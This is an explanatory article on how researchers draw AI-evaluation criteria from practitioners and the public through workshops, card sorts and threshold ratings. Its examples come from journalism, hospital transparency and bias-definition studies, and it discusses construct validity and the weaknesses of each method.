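# Eliciting practitioners' criteria for evaluating AI systems through participatory workshops

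## What are evaluation criteria, and why ask practitioners for them?

Evaluation criteria state what an AI system's output should or should not do, and people use them to judge whether the output is good enough for a particular job. Researchers increasingly draw these criteria from practitioners, the people whose work the system should support, such as nurses, teachers and reporters. They hold workshops with practitioners, ask them to write scoring rules, or co-design a test with them. They aim to settle what good work looks like before an organisation uses the system.

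AI companies publish scores for general reasoning, mathematics and coding, but an editor who wants software to summarise council meetings needs to know whether a 500-word summary of a three-hour meeting will leave out the vote that matters. In *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), the computational-journalism researcher Charlotte Li asks whether any of the published scores show which models journalists should use, and when. The article gives a reason to doubt that they do. OpenAI advertised better visual reasoning when it released GPT-5, and the model did get slightly better at tracing a photograph's source. But the investigative group Bellingcat found it much worse than an older model at working out where a picture was taken.

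Many reporters rely on what one of them calls "vibe checks", trying a tool for a while to see how it feels. CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) describes a more systematic test by the journalist Hilke Schellmann and her colleagues. They gave four chatbots the records of local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York, ran six prompts five times each, and compared the results with human-written summaries. They judged clarity, how much information was kept, factual accuracy, invented content, consistency between runs and ease of use. At about 200 words, three of the four chatbots beat the human summaries. At about 500 words, the chatbots included only around half of the facts in the human versions and invented more. Newer models have replaced all four, so the ranking is of little use now. The criteria remain more useful, as does the lesson that one overall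 accuracy figure would have hidden the gap between short and long summaries.

Another newsroom might reasonably draw up a different list. In *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism*, a briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, Dungee (2026) finds that researchers have paid little attention to how news organisations should evaluate these tools. The centre's director, Amy Mitchell, writes in the foreword that no single set of criteria works for every use. Even for two similar tasks, the best tool depends on what staff will do with the output and how often the underlying data change.

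### The main terms

"The summary reports every vote the council took" is a criterion. The share of votes in the transcript that also appear in the summary is a metric, a mathematical function that quantifies the criterion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric suits its purpose. For example, a chatbot could score perfectly on this metric by listing every procedural motion, but the editor would still reject the summary.

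A rubric is a set of criteria with rules for scoring them, often with a weight for each. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Machine-learning researchers built the early benchmarks to track progress on narrow problems such as recognising printed characters. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies now also use benchmark scores to advertise, so many people who read the scores have no background in machine learning. Li's team then held a workshop with 23 people who work in or study journalism.

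Unlike some tasks, summarization has no answer key, so a person or an automated judge must read each summary and apply the criteria. An automated judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria. Elicitation is any structured way of getting people to state what they know, value or require. Some of the studies elicit criteria from lay users, such as patients or students, who receive a service but have no professional training in it. A patient and a nurse can both judge a discharge letter, but they bring different knowledge to it, so a study of one group is weak evidence about the other.

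### How a good score can mislead

Nobody can measure "bias" or "clinical judgement" directly, the way one can measure height. Social scientists call qualities like these constructs, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is meant to measure. When construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences.

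The BBQ benchmark, a well-known test of social bias, illustrates this failure. One of its questions is roughly, "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that the passage gives no way to know. A model might pick John because it has a bias about men or because it reasons badly. To check which explanation fits the scores better, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Tests that measure the same quality should produce similar rankings (convergent validity), while tests of different qualities should agree less (discriminant validity).

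Desai and colleagues measured how strongly BBQ's accuracy score correlates, on average, with reasoning benchmarks, and subtracted the average for other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ accuracy therefore ranks models more like a reasoning test than like a bias test. It is also often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model. However, the analysis did not separate out the general ability that raises a model's scores on many tests at once. The bias benchmarks also agree poorly with one another, perhaps because "bias" covers several different things. Somebody has to decide which of those things matters in a hospital or a newsroom, because correlations cannot settle it.

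Ecological validity is the degree to which a test resembles the circumstances in which people use the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can differ when the resemblance is poor. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and four others listed the medical conditions that a good answer could name. When three language models received a whole scenario at once, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to work through the scenarios as if they were at home. Those who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and a control group that mostly relied on web searches or their own knowledge did better.

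The conversations suggest why. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information that the model needed. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the person did not take it up. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions barely predicted these problems. The participants were lay users acting out a story, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

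In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) report a smaller demonstration with newer models that points to the same weakness. They used four scripts by physicians in which a patient opens with a vague complaint and the danger appears only later. In one, a patient with vomiting that might be food poisoning turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. In 9 of 12 runs, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, this happened in none of 12 runs. Because the test used only four invented cases, these counts cannot show how often the problem occurs in practice. But a clinician would think of the criterion "asks about urgency before giving advice", and an evaluator who scores only the final diagnosis cannot tell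 whether a model meets it.

### Measurement in four steps

Social scientists have long had to measure things that people define differently, such as democracy or media bias. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a framework from social science to AI. Their worked example is text that demeans social groups.

1. Define the concept precisely. The evaluators choose which groups to consider, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then name patterns that a reader can observe, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs becomes an indicator, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text in an output.
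2. Build an instrument. Somebody has to do the counting: sociolinguists, members of the groups, paid crowdworkers or a piece of software. Human annotators need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot to reveal where they read the guidelines differently.
3. Apply it. The evaluators decide which outputs their claim will cover, draw a sample and score it.
4. Question both the definition and the instrument. Does the definition leave out anything important? Do the scores agree with related measures? What will happen if people act on them? An instrument that passes in one setting needs fresh checks in the next.

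In practice the work loops back, because a definition that looked clear on paper may prove too costly or too vague to score.

AI researchers often go straight from a word like "toxicity" to a scoring tool without first defining the word. The definition is then implicit in the tool's design, where only people with technical training can find it and object. If researchers write the definition down first, other people can help choose it. For the council summaries, an editor can say without using statistics whether "complete" means covering every speaker, every vote, or only the decisions that will affect residents.

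Practitioners can also help with the other steps. While the instrument is being built, they can supply examples of good and bad output and test whether two colleagues read a criterion the same way. Before it is applied, they can tell the evaluators which documents are typical and which are awkward. They can then help question the result, starting with whether it looks reasonable. Wallach and colleagues call this face validity and think anyone can judge it. In their example, a colleague notices that the list of demeaning patterns omits common slurs. Specialists are still needed to design the sample and work out how uncertain the scores are.

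Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, tried this with 23 members of the public in New York. About half used AI in their jobs, but the researchers did not recruit them as practitioners of any one field. Over six workshops, the participants examined an existing definition of "erasure", roughly speech that disempowers social groups by denying or flattening the differences between them. They accepted most of it but found that it dealt with single statements and missed patterns across many. One scenario described a system that kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples, and a participant said that a system which still made the same assumption after 100 prompts would be committing erasure.

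The remark required no technical knowledge. Acting on it would change both the sample and the scoring, because an evaluator who reads outputs one at a time cannot see the pattern. The study is good evidence that people outside the field can find gaps in a definition. Nguyen and colleagues did not build a new instrument, however, so it leaves open whether filling those gaps produces better scores.

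### Where the methods came from

Participatory design, the practice of involving the people who will live with a technology in designing it, emerged in Scandinavian labour settings (Mushkani, Berard et al., 2025, *Co-Producing AI*). Value-sensitive design came later and focuses on what people care about. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides et al., 2024) describes its three kinds of investigation: a conceptual one to identify who has a stake, an empirical one to learn what those people need and value, and a technical one to examine how the technology supports or violates those values. Requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering, contributed the word "elicitation" and the habit of writing each need as a statement that someone can check later.

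### Better measurements, or a rightful say

There are two reasons to involve people in an evaluation, and they can conflict. The instrumental reason is that participants know things the evaluators do not, so involving them improves the measurements. The normative reason is that people affected by a system are entitled to a say in how others judge it, whether or not their involvement improves the measurements.

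Nguyen and colleagues explicitly chose the instrumental reason. Their participants could criticise the definition, but the researchers kept the final say over it, partly because involving everyone at every stage takes too much time to repeat for each new system. Mushkani and colleagues instead treat shared decision-making as an obligation. Participants in their four Montréal workshops argued that the communities that bear the consequences should hold the decision rights. All twenty participants were researchers, industry practitioners or civil-society advocates, so their view is an argument to consider, but it is little evidence of what the wider public thinks.

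This disagreement affects how a team chooses participants and when it can drop a criterion. A team that wants better measurements can choose participants for what they know and drop any criterion that nobody can score consistently. If the team has promised people a say, it has to ask them before dropping their criterion, even if the scores would become more reliable without it. Mushkani and colleagues complain that most participatory AI projects consult people briefly, in a single phase, and leave experts to frame the problem. That is a serious fault if the project offered people a share in the decision, but it may be a sensible way to save effort if the project offered only a better test.

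Practitioners are usually worth asking for criteria both because they know the work and because the system's errors affect them. A nurse, for example, knows what a safe handover note contains and has to work from the note when the software gets it wrong.

Both reasons leave the choice of method open. The common methods differ mainly in whether participants hear one another and whether anyone watches them work. Researchers often combine methods. For example, Li and colleagues used a survey to choose the topics for their workshop.

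| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Survey | Many people answer the same set questions separately. |
| Interview | A researcher questions one person at length and follows up on the answers. |
| Focus group | A small group discusses a topic while a moderator guides the conversation. |
| Workshop | Participants work through facilitated tasks and help to define the result. |
| Delphi panel | Experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. |
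| Observation | A researcher watches people do the job and records what they attend to. |

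## How does a workshop draw criteria out of a group?

If you ask a room of reporters what makes a good AI summary, somebody will say "accuracy". Accuracy does matter, but the word alone is too vague to score a summary with. The workshop has to turn it into a specific criterion, such as "the summary reports every vote the council took". How well this works depends heavily on the order of the questions and on what participants see before they answer.

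Li and colleagues began with open questions and asked people who work in or study journalism to propose the criteria. Nguyen and colleagues gave members of the public a finished definition and asked them to find its faults. An organisation might need either approach, depending on whether it already has a draft.

### A day with 23 journalism practitioners

The journalism workshop took place in May 2025, according to *Benchmarking AI Tools for Newsrooms*, Hacks/Hackers' announcement of a later online talk. Li's team used purposive sampling, choosing participants for what they could contribute rather than at random. They invited people who had already used or built generative AI tools for news, and sought a mix of organisations, roles and years in the field. The 23 participants included an investigative reporter, a graphics reporter, a data editor, two engineers, five academics and a media relations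 lead from a software company. Seventeen had more than five years' experience in journalism, and only one came from local media.

A varied group is useful for collecting ideas, but not for estimating how many journalists hold a given view. This group also left out people with no experience of AI tools, including any who avoid them on principle and might have set stricter criteria.

Before the workshop, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important it was to benchmark AI on each task and value in a list. The team combined these ratings with earlier research and chose six use cases and six values.

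- **Use cases:** information extraction, semantic search (finding passages by meaning and not by exact wording), summarization, content transformation (such as turning a news story into a quiz), background research and fact checking.
- **Values:** accuracy, transparency, confidence or uncertainty, accountability, objectivity or bias, and timeliness.

Efficiency got no session of its own because participants had rated it lower, but they brought it up anyway. The fact-checking group talked about time saved, and the content-transformation group talked about the hours a person would need to fix the output before publication. People who rate "efficiency" in the abstract may not be thinking about the time they would spend correcting a draft, so a low rating is a weak reason to drop a topic.

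The researchers opened the day with a session for everyone, where they defined the main terms, summarised existing work on benchmarks and asked how participants' organisations currently evaluate AI. Each person then joined two 90-minute groups, one on a use case and one on a value. Each group had three or four participants and a rapporteur, a researcher who moderated the discussion and took notes. Every group worked through four sets of questions, paraphrased here.

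| Part | Groups on a use case | Groups on a value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How have you used AI for this, or how would you? What goes in and what comes out? | Where does this value arise in your work, and what makes it hard to uphold? |
| 2 | What does a high-quality result contain? Who decides, and what are the pitfalls? | How could an AI system violate this value? |
| 3 | How would you test a system on this task? What would good and bad outputs look like? | How would you test whether a system respects this value? What would good and bad outputs look like? |
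| 4 | Do suitable data exist, or what would someone have to collect, and from whom? | The same questions about data. |

The order of the parts helps people turn their memories into criteria an evaluator could use. Suppose a participant recalls summarising a council meeting. In the second part, she writes that a good summary lists the votes and names who proposed each motion. The group then has to work out general criteria from such points. In the third part, she has to describe a bad output, which tends to expose vague criteria. People can spend an hour agreeing that a summary should be "trustworthy" without defining the word, but it is hard to describe an untrustworthy summary without deciding what is wrong with it.

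The groups on values instead started with how a value could be violated. Most people would struggle to define objectivity on the spot, but an editor can probably describe several ways a story could be slanted.

### Writing before talking, and notes instead of recordings

For each question, participants had a few minutes to write on their own before anyone spoke. Once one person answers aloud, the others tend to respond to that answer, and a confident speaker can set the agenda for the next hour. Writing first makes everyone else's ideas less likely to be lost.

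Researchers have a stricter version of this procedure, the nominal group technique. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* describes up to twenty minutes of silent writing, after which participants take turns offering one idea at a time. The facilitator records the ideas word for word, and nobody discusses them until no one has any more to add. The group then clarifies the ideas and votes. The recommended maximum is seven people.

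Li's groups went from writing straight into open discussion. That leaves more time for argument, but a shy participant may not voice a good idea they have written down. Without a round of turns, the moderator has to use tact to make sure everyone is heard. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting group methods, makes a focus-group moderator responsible for encouraging debate while giving everyone room to speak and to comment on the others' views. Li's researchers also had permission to analyse what participants wrote, so an unspoken idea was not necessarily lost.

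The team trained six rapporteurs beforehand and made no audio recordings, so that participants could talk without worrying about disclosure policies. That worry is sensible in a newsroom, where a candid account of how a tool failed may involve an unpublished story or an internal system.

Notes also take less time than transcripts. *Are verbatim transcripts necessary in applied qualitative research*, which draws on two health trials in Ghana, estimates that transcribing one hour of interview takes six to ten hours. Twelve groups of 90 minutes make 18 hours of talk, so full transcripts would have taken 108 to 180 hours by hand. Speech-recognition software has since removed much of that work, so candour is now the better reason not to record.

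Without a recording, nobody can go back and check what was said. A rapporteur who is also moderating has to decide within seconds what to write down, and whatever they leave out is lost. Writing up the notes quickly helps a little. In *Conducting in-depth interviews with and without voice recorders*, experienced interviewers in Uganda wrote their accounts straight after each interview, preferably on the same day, to limit errors of memory. Li's team held a debriefing with the rapporteurs, which at least let them add impressions missing from the notes.

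### What the journalism groups came up with

Participants kept naming the same few values, but what they meant by them changed with the task. In the semantic-search group, someone suggested measuring precision (the share of returned results that are relevant) and recall (the share of all relevant documents that the system returns). According to the notes, the right balance depends on the task. A reporter looking for one memo wants precision, while one searching an archive for anything about a company wants recall and will accept some irrelevant results to get it. The group also thought diverse results could be a virtue, as long as they stayed relevant.

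The group on accuracy asked whether accuracy is objective. They also asked how anyone would know that a person doing the same task for comparison had got it right. One rapporteur said afterwards that accuracy would look different for each use case and might not make sense as a value on its own.

In the clearest case, participants said that the criteria for a good summary depend on whether a journalist will use it as raw material or the audience will read it directly. The fact-checking group made a similar distinction between internal and published text. For example, a reporter and a reader would both say they want accuracy, but a reporter who plans to return to the transcript might forgive a clumsy paraphrase, though not a missing lead. In a published summary, the same paraphrase could be an error that needs a correction. Participants also distinguished factual reports from narrative pieces,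 which need tension as well as correct facts.

All six rapporteurs noticed that participants cared about the details of their own jobs but struggled to turn those details, or their instinct for a good result, into measures that would apply to journalism in general. Even a small change in the task could make an existing test useless to them.

Everyone agreed that a journalism benchmark needs good test data, but this is hard to produce because a professional has to decide the right answers and newsrooms have little staff time to spare. Published stories are easy to obtain, but a model may have been trained on them. Private documents avoid that problem, although some participants worried that outsiders could not inspect a test built on them.

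The last of the four findings concerns differences between people and organisations. Participants wanted to test prompts by both novices and experts, since the same model may work well for one group and poorly for the other. Some newsrooms also cared about revenue and competition with digital platforms. Participants disagreed about what to build. Some wanted a standard benchmark for the industry, while many preferred a guide that each newsroom could adapt. Li and colleagues took the latter approach with their evaluation "cookbook".

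These findings rest on one group of three or four people per topic, and nobody in the accuracy or fact-checking groups had the title of reporter or editor. A professor, an AI strategist, a technology director and an engineer discussed accuracy. A director at a non-profit, an engineer and two technology directors discussed fact-checking. Some of them may well have reported or edited earlier in their careers, but their remarks are better evidence that "accuracy" needs to be broken down than of how working reporters would break it down.

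The full-day workshop produced fewer finished criteria than one might expect. It yielded candidate measures and a good account of what makes them vary, but someone still had to write the criteria.

### Testing a definition that already exists

Nguyen and colleagues had the opposite problem, because Emily Corvi and other researchers had already written a detailed definition of erasure, with twelve patterns of speech in two families. "Equalizing" speech ignores differences in people's needs or history, for instance by objecting to any special treatment for a disadvantaged group. "Homogenizing" speech treats different groups as interchangeable, denies that a group exists or excludes it.

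The participants were members of the public. The researchers recruited them with flyers, online advertisements and word of mouth, and required only that they be adults with some experience of online media or AI. Fifty-seven people completed a screening survey and received an invitation, and 23 came. Seventeen of them were between 25 and 34, and the group leaned politically liberal, so their views on a concept as contested as erasure may not hold elsewhere. A hospital, for example, could use the same activities to test a draft definition of a safe handover note, although the researchers did not try them with a profession.

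Each of the six workshops lasted two hours and followed the same sequence. The researchers linked every activity to the evidence it could provide about the definition. Besides face validity (whether the definition looks reasonable), they used several other terms from social science:

- Content validity means that the definition reflects the most important aspects of the concept. Substantive validity, a part of this, means that it includes every observable sign that belongs and none that does not.
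- Coherence means that the definition does not contradict itself.
- Differentiation means that it stays distinct from neighbouring concepts, such as demeaning speech.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the resulting measurements.

| Activity | What participants did | Evidence it can give |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experiences | Wrote situations from their own lives on sticky notes, after seeing one to three examples but not the word "erasure" | Face, content and substantive validity |
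| 2. Definitions | Heard the word and said what it meant to them | Face and content validity |
| 3. Own examples | Wrote down speech that they thought would count | Substantive validity, coherence, differentiation |
| 4. Labelling | Marked 40 statements as erasure, harmful in another way, or not harmful | Content validity, coherence, differentiation |
| 5. Critique | Annotated a one-page version of the definition, alone and then together | Substantive validity, coherence, differentiation |
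| 6. Scenarios | Discussed longer stories about AI systems and who might suffer harm | Consequential validity |

The activities can also show whether the concept matters to the people concerned, which the researchers call salience, and whether it respects their different values, which they call legitimacy.

Comparing specific statements helped participants draw distinctions they would probably have missed if asked for a definition. They said that "This event is limited to women only" excludes people but does not erase them. They judged a similar statement differently because it added that trans women should make their own spaces, which implied that trans women are not women. They concluded from the pair that exclusion counts as erasure when it denies a group recognition or legitimacy, or strengthens a harmful hierarchy. An editor could work out a rule in the same way by comparing two flawed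 council summaries, one that omits a speaker and one that omits a vote.

Participants did not resolve some disagreements. They often said that they needed to know who was speaking before they could judge a statement, and then had to ask what that meant when the speaker was software. One argued that Google should be held responsible for its AI summaries in a way that it need not be for a list of other people's web pages. Someone has to decide whether the speaker's identity belongs in the definition, because an evaluator can't settle that by collecting more examples.

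The scenarios shifted the discussion from labels to what a system ought to do. When an invented chatbot gave a bland, neutral reply to a bigoted message, one participant wanted AI to follow professional ethics, while another preferred a neutral tool that takes no moral position. They suggested alternatives that were already close to criteria, such as citing sources from several perspectives or explaining why people contest a view.

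Nguyen and colleagues recommend that a team with less time run at least the experiences, labelling and critique activities. The experiences activity gave them their richest material, labelling exposed unclear boundaries, and the critique let people respond to the actual draft. They found the examples participants wrote less reliable, because many made no sense unless the reader knew the speaker or the setting. Asking for definitions is more useful early on, when a concept is still taking shape.

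### Why the definition comes late

The researchers arrived at this order by trial and error, running four pilots with three or four adults each in the summer of 2025 and changing the plan after every one.

In the second pilot, the researchers presented the twelve patterns at the start. Participants found them too complex, did not see how anyone would use them for measurement, and advised the team to begin with open discussion. The third pilot therefore began with people's own definitions and experiences. That worked better, but the researchers then asked the group to decide whether each person's example was erasure. Participants said this "felt bad", especially when the group rejected someone's example. By the fourth pilot, people described their experiences, labelled statements that nobody in the room had written, and only then saw the definition. The discussion was livelier and produced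 more detail.

Nguyen and colleagues draw two lessons about when to show participants a definition. When participants see it early, they narrow their answers to fit it, and researchers can no longer distinguish what participants think from what they have just read. Labelling after reading the definition also feels like a comprehension test, so participants concentrate on being correct.

The other risk is that participants will approve a definition out of politeness. Those who saw the finished definition tended to say that it looked comprehensive or made sense. The researchers advise facilitators to ask directly what is missing, what is unclear and where the definition doesn't match people's experience. In the pilots, asking when and for whom a statement might be erasure worked better than asking whether it was.

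Small changes to the materials also helped. The team removed linguistics terms, cut the definition to one page, and replaced template sentences with ones a person might say. A hospital facilitator would want to make similar changes, such as showing nurses a realistic note instead of a sentence with blanks.

This was not an experiment. The team changed several things between pilots, so the order of the activities may not explain all of the improvement, and at most sixteen people took part. But the advice is easy to follow, and a team that ignores it may never find out what it missed, because a group can't set aside a definition it has already read.

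Li and colleagues also began with definitions, but of benchmarks rather than good journalism. Participants needed this background to propose a test, and they learned nothing from it about what the researchers meant by accuracy. It may still have nudged them towards familiar machine-learning measures such as precision and recall.

### What people leave out

The drawback of withholding the definition is that a group will not think of everything on its own. Across all six workshops, nobody produced an example for six of the twelve patterns. Three of these involved refusing to treat groups differently or to accommodate their needs, and three involved excluding a group. When participants later saw the list, they agreed that these patterns were also erasure.

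That agreement deserves some suspicion, because people readily approved of the definition as a whole. Participants did question whether every kind of exclusion belonged, so their approval wasn't automatic, but recognising a pattern on a handout is still weaker evidence than bringing it up unprompted.

It is also hard to know why participants leave something out. They may not mention it because it is rare, because it did not occur to them in two hours, or because it seems too obvious to say. A nurse asked about handover notes might never mention that the note should be about the right patient. Nguyen and colleagues treat the examples as evidence of what is foremost in people's minds and look to subject experts to fill in the rest. A team that writes criteria from a single brainstorm should expect such gaps, some of which may be important.

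Participants also raised examples that the definition didn't cover. Several described a failure to credit creators, and one mentioned companies that repackage mahjong, a Chinese game, and sell it as their own invention. Others said that labels such as "conspiracy theorist" or "anti-vaxxer" erase people by giving others permission to stop listening. The unprompted examples missed parts of the experts' list but also added to it, which is a good reason to use both.

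### From notes to themes

A workshop produces hours of talk or a stack of notes, which researchers usually reduce by thematic coding. They attach short labels, called codes, to passages and then group the codes into themes. Nguyen and colleagues video-recorded their sessions, transcribed them and worked in four stages.

1. They read the transcripts and coded definitions, examples and comments on the draft. This is open coding, because the labels come from the material and not from a list made in advance.
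2. They grouped related codes into broader themes, such as "controlling the narrative" or "conflating social groups". This is axial coding.
3. They compared the themes with the twelve patterns and sorted the results into alignment, boundary tensions and gaps.
4. They looked for patterns that nobody had raised or that participants had rejected.

Stage four is easy to skip because a transcript doesn't show what is missing from it. If the researchers had skipped it, they could have reported that participants' examples matched the definition without noticing that half of the patterns had no example.

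Each stage depends on somebody's judgement. For example, one participant said he was Taiwanese and was told that he was Chinese. The researchers classified this as failing to recognise a group. It would fit the pattern of conflating two groups about as well, and a different analyst might have put it there. The choice does little harm here because both patterns were already in the definition.

The researchers' judgement matters more when it decides which suggestions enter the definition. Participants offered both missing credit and dismissive labels as forms of erasure. The researchers proposed adding missing credit to the definition but left the labels as an open question, reasoning that "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" describe political positions, not marginalised groups. That distinction is reasonable, but it is part of the existing definition, and the researchers were using it to judge a challenge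 to that definition. A more conservative group might have pressed the point harder.

Four of the team's six members had helped write the original definition. One of the four, Hannah Washington, stayed out of the coding to avoid biasing it, a precaution other teams could copy, but did check whether apparent gaps were real or came from a misunderstanding of the theory. The paper mentions no similar limit on the other three, so the definition's creators may have had considerable influence over the verdict. Some influence is hard to avoid, because someone has to know the theory well enough to spot a misunderstanding.

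Li and colleagues coded their rapporteurs' notes with reflexive thematic analysis, which openly treats the researcher's interpretation as part of the work. The notes contained participants' remarks about internal and published summaries, factual and narrative stories, and the size and format of documents. The researchers grouped these remarks under a theme about general measures and specific contexts. They then added their own recommendation that anyone who builds a benchmark should map the ways a task can vary.

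In that study, a rapporteur also interpreted the discussion by choosing what to write down, and the team interpreted it again by coding the notes. A second analyst could re-code the notes and perhaps find other themes, but could not recover a remark that the rapporteur had missed. Taking the results back to practitioners can partly remedy this. When Li's team later showed a prototype to practitioners in a webinar, the audience again raised the details of the task and the shortage of newsroom staff to do the checking. This supports two of the four findings, but only modestly, because the prototype already reflected the team's interpretation of the workshop.

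## How do participants rank criteria and set minimum standards?

After a workshop, an editor might have twenty criteria for council summaries, from "reports every vote" to "reads smoothly". She still needs to know which failures should keep the software out of the newsroom and how many missed votes are too many. To find out, researchers ask participants to sort criteria into tiers, rate them on a scale, set a minimum for a particular use, or vote on concrete proposals. These exercises measure different things, so the same people can give answers that seem inconsistent.

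Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, used all four with one panel at Geneva University Hospitals to find out what staff and patients need from a "transparent" AI system. Their "indicators" are criteria for transparency, such as telling people when AI is in use or stating how confident the model is. Most concern what the hospital discloses and who checks the system, and are little help in judging whether a particular output is good.

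### Six workshops in Geneva

The team accepted 31 of 44 applicants: 11 health professionals, six communication and administrative staff, four software developers, a researcher, three medical students, four patients, an informal caregiver and a parent. Four more people joined from the fourth workshop because others had dropped out, and 20 to 29 people attended each session. They worked in groups of about five to ten that mixed these roles. The published results pool everyone's answers, and health professionals made up only about a third of the original panel, so the percentages below do not measure what clinicians want.

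Each workshop lasted an hour, short enough for a lunch break, and built on the earlier ones.

1. Participants answered seven open questions on sticky notes and discussed their answers. Three researchers sorted 275 statements into 74 categories and ten themes.
2. Participants sorted indicators into tiers of importance.
3. For five clinical scenarios, they rated the risk and the minimum transparency they would need to accept the use.
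4. They heard a short briefing on explainability (how far people can see why a system produced its output) and repeated the ratings.
5. Lawyers answered questions from the earlier sessions, for instance about liability and consent.
6. Participants voted on concrete ways for the hospital to meet the indicators.

### Sorting cards into tiers

For the card sort, the researchers drew 26 candidate indicators from a Swiss e-government standard, the EU AI Act and an index of how much AI developers disclose, then cut them to 18. Each participant placed each card in one of three tiers (essential, useful but not essential, or accessory), and the group argued briefly after every card. The facilitators gave participants the rule "the impossible does not exist", which meant they should ignore feasibility. This keeps a nurse, for example, from dropping a real need because she assumes the IT department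 can't meet it.

Human review of automated decisions ranked highest, with 84% of participants calling it essential and none calling it accessory. Explaining the factors behind a decision, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence tied at 68%. The two indicators on environmental impact came last, at 4%. All the published shares are multiples of four, which suggests that 25 people voted. If so, 84% is 21 people and 4% is one.

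A card sort is quick and shows clearly which criteria participants rate highest and lowest. It is less useful for ranking those in between, because participants can call as many cards essential as they like. Adding up the shares shows that the average person put eight of the 18 indicators in the top tier, so a hospital that could use only three would still have to choose among them.

Participants can rank only the criteria that have cards. Data confidentiality and patient consent kept coming up in discussion but had no cards until the researchers added them in the sixth workshop, bringing the final list to 20. Teams also can't infer priorities just from how often people raise a topic. The largest theme in the first workshop, with 82 coded statements, included sustainability alongside governance, data misuse and jobs, yet the environmental cards ranked last.

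### Setting a minimum for each use

Participants in the third workshop rated how much transparency would be enough on a scale from 1 to 10, and their answers could vary with what the AI does. The table gives the average minimum after the briefing, first across all 18 indicators and then for two of them.

| What the AI does | All 18 indicators | Human review | Access to a human contact |
|---|---|---|---|
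| Informs patients through a public chatbot | 6.54 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Summarises documents for a clinician | 7.18 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Helps decide who is seen first (triage) | 7.44 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Proposes a diagnosis | 7.68 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Recommends treatment | 7.71 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

Bjelogrlic and colleagues emphasise that the overall minimum rises with the depth of the AI's involvement, from about 6.5 to just above 7.7. More than half of that rise comes between the first two scenarios, in which the AI only informs somebody, and the minimums for the last two are practically equal. The demand for human review and human contact peaks at triage, where participants also saw the most risk. A hospital that used only the overall averages would miss this peak. Individual answers varied a lot, with standard deviations typically between two and four points, so small differences between averages mean little.

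The criteria rank differently by minimum threshold than they did in the card sort. Human review drops to third place, behind stating the model's confidence and explaining the factors behind a decision. Only 32% had called reports on performance and bias essential, but the average minimum for them was high, at 8.1. Perhaps participants felt they didn't need such a report, but that a vague one would be useless.

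The main weakness of these thresholds is that a point of transparency has no fixed meaning. Nobody can inspect a system and establish that it scores 7.7, so the numbers can help to compare uses but can't serve as a pass mark. An error rate is easier to test. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, staff in a hospital radiology department said how often people and AI may make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis. The 44 radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 6.8% for AI and 11.3% for humans. The standard deviation for AI was 8.8 percentage points, larger than the average, so the department hardly had a common standard. The researchers excluded one person who would have accepted an AI error rate of 80%, and including that answer would raise the AI average to about 8.4%.

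Asking only for an acceptable error rate also leaves out what people would get in return. The threshold technique includes this benefit. In *Different diseases, different needs*, a survey about gene therapy for rare inherited disorders, respondents chose between current care and a treatment with greater benefit and greater risk. The researchers then varied the risk until the respondent switched. The switching point is the most risk that person will accept for that benefit. Workshop facilitators could similarly offer an editor a tool that saves two hours per meeting but misses one vote in 200, then one in 100, then one in 50, until she would rather read the transcript herself.

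Participants who set a minimum standard can only predict what they will tolerate. Before a British hospital service introduced software to prioritise chest X-rays, radiologists and radiographers expected to tolerate some false alarms, which they preferred to missed disease. After using it, few found the actual level of false alarms acceptable, according to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*.

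### Does a briefing change the minimum?

People might demand a lot of transparency because they don't understand the technology, or too little because they overestimate what an explanation can tell them. The fourth Geneva workshop tested whether a briefing of up to 20 minutes would change the ratings. The briefing covered "black box" models, several methods for explaining or interpreting their outputs, and the limits of each.

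The average for each scenario moved by at most 0.25 points, far less than the spread of answers. The paper's discussion section describes participants wanting more transparency as their understanding grew, but its results show no detectable change. The biggest shift for a single indicator was 0.64 points, for giving concrete examples of what the system can and can't do. A talk about limits could plausibly have that effect, but with 18 indicators, one may well move that far by chance.

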